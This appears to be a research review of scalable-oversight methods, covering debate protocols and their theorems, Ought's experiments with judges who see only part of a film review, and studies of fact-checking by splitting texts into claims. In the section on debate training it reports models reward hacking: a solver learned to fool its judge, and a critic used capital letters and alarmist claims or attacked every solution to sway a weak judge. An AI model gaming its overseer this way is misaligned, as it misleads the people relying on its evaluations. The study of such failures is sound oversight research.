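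2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it, and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Bob can say, for instance, that exactly one is false without saying which.
4. A program compares what these probabilities imply about the question with Bob's earlier probability. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains and Bob loses. If they differ in the other direction, Bob gains.
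5. Alice picks the subclaim on which Bob seems most wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the question. The stakes rise each round.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains if Bob's probability was off in the direction Alice predicted.

In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%, say that exactly one is false, and reject the conclusion without contradiction. Suppose Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. Alice gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens in 99 cases out of 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false, so the average gain is zero. To gain on average, Alice would need information about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

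Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Alice's average payoff. Let *d* be the depth of the debate and ρ (rho) a number that describes how fragile the argument is. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a sufficiently robust argument, then whatever Bob does,

$$\text{payoff} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds the payoff to

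$$\text{payoff} \le \frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where η (eta) is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. An Alice who is right 80% of the time can therefore expect only about 80% of what an honest Alice could earn, so training should favour correct answers. These are averages over many questions, and they don't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate.

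Bob needs a modest multiple of Alice's computing power if Alice presents only a few subclaims at a time. The multiple grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so presenting 100 at once would be infeasible. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing Bob needs the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

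### The stability assumption

The requirement that the argument be robust is called ρ-stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the answer to the main question then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the changes are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In an argument of 100 necessary steps, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

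An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice who has no stable argument also loses. The protocol therefore rejects both the sound 100-step argument and the flawed one, without telling them apart. That is a safe way to fail, but it rules out ordinary mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

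Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how easily errors among them could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues there. Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. The number ρ is the same as before, and if Alice's answer is wrong, Bob's pick has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim:

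| What Alice claims | False parts needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a false part | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 steps of an argument hold | 1 of 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Most of 99 papers agree, and 50 of them do | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 |
| Most of 99 papers agree, and 66 of them do | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 |
| At least 80% of a 30-claim biography is true, and in fact all of it is | 7 of 30 | 23% | 4.3 |

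Over several rounds these chances multiply. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, a debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a wrong answer, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. With ρ at 100, the guaranteed chance falls to one in a million. Li and colleagues' protocol also improves on the earlier one because its guarantee covers each individual question and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

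Their most important result is a proof that no protocol can need substantially fewer human judgements if all it can do is ask a human questions and use the answers. Fragile arguments are therefore a problem for this whole family of methods, and better debating rules won't remove it. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust such arguments anyway when each step rests on a fuzzy human judgement. That's reasonable for a survey of drug trials, but less reassuring for a plan to secure a computer network, where a single weakness may really be enough to defeat the plan.

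### What happens in training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long reading passages and models with one to eight billion parameters. The training didn't work, with Bob, the estimator, staying at around 60% accuracy and Alice, the prover, barely changing and rarely earning a positive reward. In one sample debate from a trained model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but they also list the models' small size as a limitation. Model size seems to me at least as likely an explanation, since a prover that can't write a relevant subclaim never reaches the situation the theory describes. The paper didn't test obfuscated arguments.

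Simpler forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe training at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, where one model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and a third judged it. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With the critic, peak accuracy recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. But the critic used capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws to try to sway the judge, and in early experiments accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of its criticism. In *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), solutions also improved, but the critic learned to attack everything, so a weak judge rejected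 more and more correct solutions. In both experiments the models argued about a complete solution and did not recursively split it into subclaims, so the results support criticism more than decomposition.

### The wider case against splitting problems up

Some sceptics doubt that factored cognition works well even when everyone involved is honest. Companies have strong financial reasons to split work well, but they often fail. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, but together they may well produce a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. Ten engineers on a project spend much of their time explaining things to each other, because a problem in one person's part may be best fixed in another's, as when the best fix for a faulty laser is a different algorithm. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each couldn't keep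 up with the explaining. An oversight scheme that splits problems repeatedly needs the splitting to work at every level, since one subproblem that can't be split well can spoil the answer.

Defenders reply that economists trace many of the inefficiencies of firms to people's conflicting interests, whereas copies of an AI system can share a goal. The sceptics answer that passing on information takes a lot of time and effort even among people who want the same thing. In one house during the pandemic, residents who trusted each other still spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could do, until they put a price on infection risk.

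A better reply is that a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy of a model. The sceptics grant this, but say that if so much depends on it, researchers should test such procedures on people first. The argument from size is more contentious. Repeated amplification could in theory imitate an organisation far larger than any that exists, which might make new strategies possible, but human bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow. Defenders can fairly point out that small teams often beat individuals, so splitting work must help up to some point.

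Most of these examples are about producing work, while factored evaluation splits up only the judging of work. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone who reviews a contract one clause at a time still needs to know what the owner wants and what the other clauses say.

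## Experiments with human judges who see only one part

Researchers can find out how much context a judge needs by withholding it. In 2019, Ought ran two sets of experiments in which people judged statements about a published review without reading it.

### An honest expert and a malicious one

In the earlier set, the judge had to work out what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words. Two experts had read the whole review and each proposed an answer, but one was trying to trick the judge into choosing a wrong one. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge with the same reading limit had to decide which reply was honest. That judge could ask more questions too, and this continued until a judge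 could choose without asking anything.

In the 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller demonstrated the idea with the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One expert says it could never have worked, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article. The judges' questions lead to the television programme *MythBusters*, whose presenters built a small boat from the material, and then to whether the presenters thought the material would work at full size. One expert quotes a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quotes one in which the presenters doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier from it. The last judge can easily see which quotation answers the question. Stuhlmüller hoped to have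 fairly conclusive evidence, for limited sets of questions, within about a year.

Later in 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably on the reviews. It had expected participants to discover good strategies by playing repeatedly, but many of their tactics suited only Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, so Ought began giving the same question to several people and taking a vote, which worsened an existing problem with the amount of work. In an extreme case, one question about a review that could be read in a few minutes grew into 42 subquestions. Twenty-two people worked on them for over two months, in 195 assignments, without answering the original question.

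Ought had the two experts agree on one line of questioning to pursue and concede everything else. This greatly reduced the work, but made the result depend on the experts choosing a line that exposes the wrong answer. Another strategy was to have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer before anyone judged it. Ought's next experiment took a similar form.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

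Ought published this experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim could be true or false, but the staff member had to be at least 90% sure which. The staff member then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and finding quotes to support each one. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

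Each judge saw one step. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was. At least four people judged every step. Ought combined the results with a weakest-link rule, so it accepted a claim only if every step looked likely to be valid.

Ought tested each claim in three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting and opposing quotes, and at depth 2, the argument also had subclaims, each with its own quotes. Depth 0 checked whether people could guess the answer from the claim alone, and they couldn't. They gave true and false claims the same median probability of 50%, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right. Forty-nine of the 51 arguments received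 enough judgements at every step for the main analysis. At depth 2, these 49 arguments had 207 steps, or about four each, and the judges made 1,552 judgements of those steps.

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth 0: claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1: claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
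| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. At depth 2 the method accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The judges were right about 34 of the 49 claims, while an overseer who rejected everything would have been right about 25.

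Even these modest figures are probably too favourable. To get one verdict on a step from several judgements, Ought had to decide which judgement to use (the median, for instance, or one of the lowest) and how high it had to be. Ought chose both settings after seeing the data, and chose them separately for each depth. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2:

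| Judgement used for each step | Probability it had to exceed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile (the median) | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

In the best setting, an argument passed only if hardly any of its roughly 32 judgements fell below 23%, so a single sceptical judge could be enough to reject it. This is a strange rule, and someone who had to choose in advance would more likely have picked the median. With the median and a threshold of 75%, the method was no more accurate than judges who had seen no evidence at all, and two in five of the claims it accepted were false.

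The small number of arguments adds uncertainty. Even if Ought had fixed the settings beforehand, 34 correct verdicts out of 49 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 56% and 82%. The precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 accepted claims, so the true figure could be as low as 0.59.

The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for factored evaluation, because depth-1 judges saw the whole one-step argument, while each depth-2 judge saw only part of one. Ought said that its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. Some depth-2 judges also had the advantage of seeing up to 600 characters of evidence and rebuttal, while depth-1 judges saw 400. Nobody judged a complete depth-2 argument. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people can use quotes and subclaims to tell true claims from false ones, but almost none that splitting up the judging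 helps.

The judges did notice some real flaws. Ought took the 25th-percentile judgement of every step and looked for arguments in which at least one step fell below 25%. It found nine such arguments for false claims and one for a true claim. But people who judged the same step often disagreed widely, even though they were judging only a few lines from a film review. On average, they thought most steps were more likely valid than not, even in arguments for false claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that current oversight protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement of each subtask. In alignment research, experts will disagree on some subtasks, such as judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming.

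### Why the judges went wrong

Ought examined the method's errors under the setting that used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the method accepted and 12 true claims that it rejected. The method failed in a different way in each of three published examples.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these could reasonably think of teenagers. In fact, the reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and didn't fit in a short rebuttal quote. Ought found many claims like this and described them in terms of probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quote and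 *t* the full text, then

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

This breaks local checkability. The quotes do support the claim, so even a better judge who saw the same quotes would probably make the same mistake. More context would help, but the amount needed varies. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough, but the rules allowed only 200. In other cases, the relevant context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

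According to another false claim, the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad that its political statement had reached audiences around the world anyway. The four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political view of Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. All four could be true and the claim still false, because the reviewer might have been glad for some other reason. In fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that no subclaim connected the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and no quote could state the flaw directly.

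The problem here was that people checked the step from the subclaims to the claim unreliably. Ought lists overlooked gaps in the evidence as a cause of eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims. Local checkability and coverage both held, because the judges could see the claim and all four subclaims, and Ought had people check the step between them. A fact-checking program that verified the four subclaims separately would have the more basic problem that coverage would fail too, because none of its checks would test whether the subclaims together establish the claim.

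The remaining example is a favourable review of a film about a woman called Ruth. In one paragraph, the reviewer describes an old racist at the nursing home where Ruth works, a driver whose truck belches black smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the book Ruth is reading. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but a judge who saw only one or two of its sentences would have little reason to believe that the reviewer liked the film.

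Local checkability fails here as well, because the praise is spread over a longer passage than the judge is allowed to see. Ought expected larger arguments with more steps to help. But dividing the paragraph into more pieces could make aggregation harder, because each sentence would be weak evidence by itself, and a weakest-link rule can't combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case.

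Some of the errors had little to do with splitting. Mistakes by the people who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections, and three of the nine wrongly accepted claims weren't clearly false. Ought proposed having more people review the claims, letting the opposing expert explain objections in words, and making each step simpler. It had not tried any of these changes when it published the results.

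Film reviews should have been easy material because every claim was about what a single page says, so nobody had to search for evidence or judge a source's reliability. Ought's staff also chose claims that suited short arguments. But a claim about a review can still be hard to judge from only part of it. A single sentence is enough to show where Edda Torvik died, but a reader may need the whole review to tell whether a critic is being ironic or what exactly the critic admires.

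### Showing people the parts and the whole

People who see the whole text may still miss a single false sentence. By the usual standard, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this standard when they give one verdict on a whole summary. They took about 22,000 summaries with human verdicts from four datasets and had five language models judge the sentences one at a time. In two datasets, the human verdicts correlated more closely with the average of the sentence verdicts than with the lowest one for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

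To check whether the models were too strict, a person reviewed a sample of summaries that people had accepted but that contained sentences all five models had rejected. Of the 78 rejected sentences, 61 were unsupported. Readers of whole summaries therefore seem to let through some errors that would fail a summary under a weakest-link rule. This is a good reason to have people check each sentence, but it doesn't justify hiding the other sentences from them.

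Fact-checking studies sometimes let judges see the whole response. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people labelled 1,952 claims taken from language models' answers. For each claim, they read the question and the full response, and looked through up to ten web pages for evidence. The work took 294 hours, or about three minutes per label. These people had the context that Ought's judges lacked, so the quality of their labels doesn't show how well people would do without it.

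*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a list of claims helps people compare ordinary chatbot answers when they can also see the whole text. Participants chose the more helpful of two answers, the kind of comparison developers use to train language models. GPT-4 splits both answers into claims. The interface prints less relevant claims in paler grey and draws labelled links between similar claims in the two answers. The full answers stay available, and users can hide the claims.

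Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people, who each compared five pairs of answers with the interface and five without it. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference recorded in a dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3% with the interface. The gain was 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who had rated themselves completely certain. The average comparison took 18 seconds longer with the interface.

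The improvement is statistically significant, but it comes from only ten pairs of answers. The researchers had also removed conversations that required professional knowledge, which are the ones where an overseer would most need help. They scored participants against the original rater's preference, which is a judgment rather than a fact like a date of death, so a participant who disagreed with the rater for a good reason was counted as wrong.

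It is also unclear how much of the gain came from splitting. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. Each version had only 108 comparisons, so these differences amount to one and four correct answers. The researchers also simulated raters with a language model, varying how consistently they chose the answer they scored higher. All the versions that split the text helped the least consistent raters. The benefit levelled off for more consistent raters, which the researchers attribute to the simulation weighting all comparisons between claims equally.

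One participant warned that with the interface "you do not read the text as a whole". Shi and colleagues also say that the interface doesn't suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, and several of Ought's hardest claims depended on these qualities. The two experiments are compatible, because a list of claims can help someone who also has the full text and still be a poor substitute for it. Only Ought's experiment tested judges without the full text, which is how an overseer has to work when the text is too long or too difficult to read.

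### What small studies can settle

A study of 49 film reviews can establish that a kind of failure exists, since one clear case is enough. The activists example shows that an honest judge with accurate quotes can be led to a false conclusion. The study can't show how often this would happen with research papers or plans, and it is far too small to measure a modest benefit from splitting. If the true accuracies were 65% and 69%, researchers using separate sets of arguments would need roughly 2,000 arguments for each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

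Later studies with people haven't filled the gap. Recchia and colleagues tested other ways of helping human judges and found no overall advantage. As of July 2025, they knew of no public test in which an oversight method helped people more than freely questioning a modern frontier model did. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still lists as an open question which tasks people can usefully split.

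Ought did not run the larger study. It ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which was first a forecasting tool and later an assistant for reviewing research. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored evaluation among the "yet unproven approaches" to training AI systems that exceed human performance.

In a 2022 Q&A, Ought's staff said that choosing the right task for the experiments had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. Their findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on the task, so they doubted the results would hold in real use.

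Ought kept splitting up questions, though, and used the method in Elicit to produce answers as well as to check them. Its staff gave the example of asking whether a medical trial was double-blind (neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the treatment). The system could break this down into whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Answering that last question is much more like looking up a date in a biography than working out what a film critic admires.

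## Checking the same text whole and split into claims

Ought's film-review experiment couldn't show whether splitting a judgement helps, because nobody judged the longer arguments whole for comparison. Fact-checking with language models makes this comparison easy, because researchers can ask a verifier for one verdict on a whole text, then split the text into claims and ask the same verifier about each one.

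Splitting a text into claims could plausibly make checking more accurate. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that a verifier judging a whole response can miss an isolated error surrounded by correct statements. *VERDI* (2026) illustrates this with statements about a job applicant. When the prompt asks whether the statements are accurate, the model replies that they appear consistent with the résumé. When the prompt tells it to extract and check each claim, it confirms that the applicant has used Python for five years, but finds no mention in the résumé of leading a team of ten. This single example doesn't show how often splitting helps.

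### Elicit's Factored Verification

George and Stuhlmüller developed Factored Verification at Elicit and presented it as a possible step towards scalable oversight. A language model assigns a probability to each claim in a summary, and the program flags the summary if the product of these probabilities falls below a threshold. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) George and Stuhlmüller couldn't get probabilities from ChatGPT, so they counted each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. With ChatGPT, a single "no" therefore makes the product zero and flags the summary.

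They tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle false statement. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| How the model checked a summary | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt, verdict only | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| One prompt, step-by-step reasoning | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| One prompt, listing and checking every claim | 63.3% | not reported |
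| A separate prompt for each claim | 71.2% | 76.2% |

The ChatGPT column is some of the best evidence that splitting helps. Listing the claims and checking them all in one prompt did little better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while checking them in separate prompts added another eight points. So the benefit seems to come from judging each claim in isolation, not just from going through the claims one by one.

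For GPT-4, separate prompts were only 0.7 points better than step-by-step reasoning. That difference of 28 summaries out of 4,000 could easily be chance. The two methods also differed in more than the splitting, because GPT-4 reasoned in writing about whole summaries but gave only a probability for each claim. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the splitting. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4 did much worse than guessing, which George and Stuhlmüller attribute to peculiarities of that prompt.

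Later work suggests that even ChatGPT's gain from separate prompts may reflect the limits of a model not trained for the task. *ElementCheck* describes VeriFastScore, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to extract and check all of a text's claims in roughly one pass. Its scores correlate strongly with those of VeriScore, a slower program that checks claims separately. This suggests that a model can learn to do the separate checks together, though it doesn't show that VeriFastScore is more accurate than VeriScore.

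George and Stuhlmüller's case for oversight relies more on a task from Elicit's own work, in which models answered questions by summarising eight scientific abstracts. They had tried having contractors without expertise in the subject check such answers, but the contractors agreed with each other on only 38% of unsupported claims. Many errors were subtle, such as slightly exaggerating a result or implying a link between two separate findings. George and Stuhlmüller say they would probably have missed many of these errors without GPT-4's criticisms. They inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" ones but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

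They also used the criticisms to correct the summaries. When they asked GPT-4 to find and fix its own false claims, their method detected over a third more errors than before. When GPT-4 criticised each sentence separately before revising, the method detected about 45% fewer. But the same kind of check both guided the revisions and scored them, so some of this drop may be errors that the check misses rather than errors that were fixed. GPT-4 was also checking its own work, which is useful but doesn't show that a weaker overseer could do the same.

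### The same split with a weak and a strong verifier

Hu and colleagues tried to explain why splitting helped in some studies and hurt in others. They compared three ways of splitting texts, using several verifiers and four datasets. In the unsplit condition, the program used the original text to search for evidence and to reach a verdict.

One dataset, WiCE, contains Wikipedia sentences that average 34 tokens, or roughly 25 words. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50. AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models trained to compare a statement with evidence, and MiniCheck is the stronger one.

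| How the program split the sentence | Average number of claims | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 1 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| VeriScore's method (keeps only checkable claims) | 2.6 | 52.2 | 74.7 |
| WiCE's own method | 3.1 | 56.3 | 76.8 |
| FActScore's method | 3.9 | 56.9 | 71.1 |

Every method of splitting text into claims made MiniCheck worse. With FActScore's method, it became slightly better at rejecting unsupported sentences, but the share of supported sentences it accepted fell from 73% to 53%. This is expected when a text has to pass several fallible checks instead of one.

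AlignScore's gain is much less certain. Two points of balanced accuracy is about nine more correct verdicts here, and AlignScore was still not far above guessing. The gain also depended on which model did the splitting. The figures in the table are for claims written by GPT-4o-mini. When Llama 3.1 8B split the sentences by FActScore's method, splitting no longer helped AlignScore, which fell to 52.4, and it still hurt MiniCheck, the stronger verifier, which fell to 70.9.

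Results on longer texts were more mixed. The texts in FELM, ChatGPT's answers to questions about world knowledge, are about twice as long as the WiCE sentences. Splitting them with VeriScore's method improved the accuracy of all three verifiers, including the strongest, GPT-4o-mini, which rose from 65.3 to 67.3. FActScore's method produced more claims and lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 57.9. So splitting can help a strong verifier, provided it doesn't produce too many claims.

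On much longer answers from Bing Chat, splitting changed how readily the verifiers accepted answers more than it changed their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. FActScore's method broke each answer into 58 claims on average. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the correct answers when it saw them whole and 17% when it checked the claims. MiniCheck's acceptance of correct answers rose from 23% to 87% with splitting, but it then accepted most of the incorrect answers too. After splitting, both verifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

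The aggregation rule helps explain GPT-4o-mini's collapse. Suppose a verifier gives 57 claims a score of 0.95 and one claim a score of 0.01. The harmonic mean is

$$\frac{58}{57/0.95 + 1/0.01} = \frac{58}{160} \approx 0.36$$

This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so one confident mistake is enough to reject an answer whose other 57 claims all passed.

### What goes missing between a text and its claims

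Hu and colleagues looked at texts that a verifier had judged correctly when whole but incorrectly after splitting. The splitting had gone wrong in several ways, and the most serious for oversight is the loss of logical relationships. One text said that the French authorities cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 people because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. The program split this into one claim about the visas and one about the deportations. Both could be true and the text still false, if the authorities acted for some other reason. A better verifier can't correct this failure of coverage, because neither claim includes the reason.

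Sometimes the program dropped the main point. It extracted the claim "Other countries have proved something" from a statement that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine. Other claims were too vague to check alone. The program split a sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium into several claims about "the bacterium", without specifying which one.

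The program could also split text into too many claims. It turned a chatbot's cautious answer about a Russian fighter aircraft into a long list of claims that included "I am an AI language model." Checking such claims costs money and gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake.

The oddest failure involved a text stating that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal had founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The model that split the text apparently detected the error and wrote claims that the two men had founded neither institution. A verifier would accept all of these claims, so the program would report that a false text was true.

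FActScore's method tended to split too much, while VeriScore's tended to leave things out. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors, and people who reviewed 100 cases agreed with it 83% of the time. The study counted lost relationships between statements together with other omissions, so it doesn't show how often relationships were lost. These losses may not matter much in ordinary biographies, but in an argument, the relationships are often what the overseer most needs to check.

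Some of the lost accuracy is easy to recover. When Hu and colleagues had a model find these errors and rewrite the claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on FELM with FActScore's method rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above its score on whole answers. Poor splitting therefore accounted for most of the loss in that test.

### Simpler claims and more noise

Hu and colleagues summarise the trade-off in a simple model. Let *A*(*k*) be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k*ₒ, and the claims have a lower average complexity *k*_d. One search for evidence goes wrong with probability *e*ᵣ. After splitting, the program runs many searches, which together introduce an error *E*ᵣ, and the splitting itself introduces an error *E*_d. The expected accuracies are

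$$\text{whole: } A(k_o)(1-e_r) \qquad\qquad \text{split: } A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r)$$

Suppose *e*ᵣ is 5%, *E*_d is 5% and *E*ᵣ is 10%. A weak verifier that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on claims improves from 57% to 68% when the text is split. A strong verifier that is 90% accurate on whole texts and 94% accurate on claims falls from about 86% to 80%. The noise is the same for both, but the strong verifier gains less from simpler material. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the errors in their formula, so the formula is an untested explanation of their results.

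They did test one prediction, that splitting should help more as texts get longer. They combined annotated sentences from Bing Chat's answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

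This is stronger evidence for splitting than AlignScore's two-point gain on WiCE, because this gain is large and appears where the theory predicts. But the best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. FActScore's method usually produces several claims per sentence, so it may split text well beyond the point where splitting helps.

Another test was less convincing. When Hu and colleagues added the preceding sentences to each WiCE sentence, MiniCheck's accuracy on the unsplit texts fell from 80.0 to 55.5, and splitting raised it by at most one point. Splitting no longer lowered accuracy, but it recovered almost none of the 24.5 points lost to the extra length.

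### Finding the right evidence for each claim

A program that splits a text into claims usually also searches for evidence on each one, so a gain in accuracy could come from better searches rather than easier judgements. The *MiniCheck* paper (2024) tested the effect on judgement alone by giving each verifier the evidence in advance. Splitting improved GPT-4's average accuracy across a collection of fact-checking datasets by only 0.3 points, while raising the cost from $107 to $212. For the seven smaller verifiers, the change ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3.

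Among those smaller verifiers, the weaker ones didn't consistently benefit from splitting. The weakest of the seven, SummaC-CV, lost the most. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, but a weaker verifier lost 1.9. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence, even where it isn't necessary for judging it. A search may find no single page that covers everything in a sentence, but find good pages on each part.

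Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, directly studied the matching of evidence to claims. (The "alignment" in the title means this matching, not AI alignment.) They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events into 1,169 claims. Three doctoral students divided up the claims, with 300 going to more than one student, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified each verdict. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true or false, except those that remained unverified.

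The model's F1 score was 0.564 when it was given a whole rumour with all its evidence. In the split versions, it was given each claim with either the sentences the students had matched to that claim or all the evidence for the rumour, repeated each time. Some versions also included a verdict on each claim.

| Verdicts on the claims | Matched evidence | Repeated evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts from the students | 0.627 | 0.587 |
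| Qwen3-14B's own predictions | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |

The gain from 0.564 to 0.627 is statistically significant, but it required giving the model the correct verdict on every claim as well as matched evidence. With matched evidence alone, the model did slightly worse than it had on whole rumours. The best result is also lower than one might expect from a model that had been given the correct verdicts, which suggests that it had trouble combining them. The students chose the evidence to justify verdicts they had already reached, so people had done much of the hard work before the model saw it.

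An overseer usually has to predict the verdicts. With repeated evidence, using predicted verdicts lowered the score to 0.434. Qwen3-14B labelled 24% of the claims false when only about 9% were, and just over a quarter of those labels were correct. Its mistaken verdicts lowered the score much less when the final step also had matched evidence, perhaps because the model could then detect that some of them were wrong. The resulting score of 0.596 is higher than the score for whole rumours, but the difference may be due to variation between runs.

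Akhter and colleagues also tried splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts on two other datasets. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and has several sources for each statement, the F1 score fell by 0.067, from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, it fell by 0.011, which could be due to chance. All these results come from one model, and Akhter and colleagues warn that other models may handle the split material differently.

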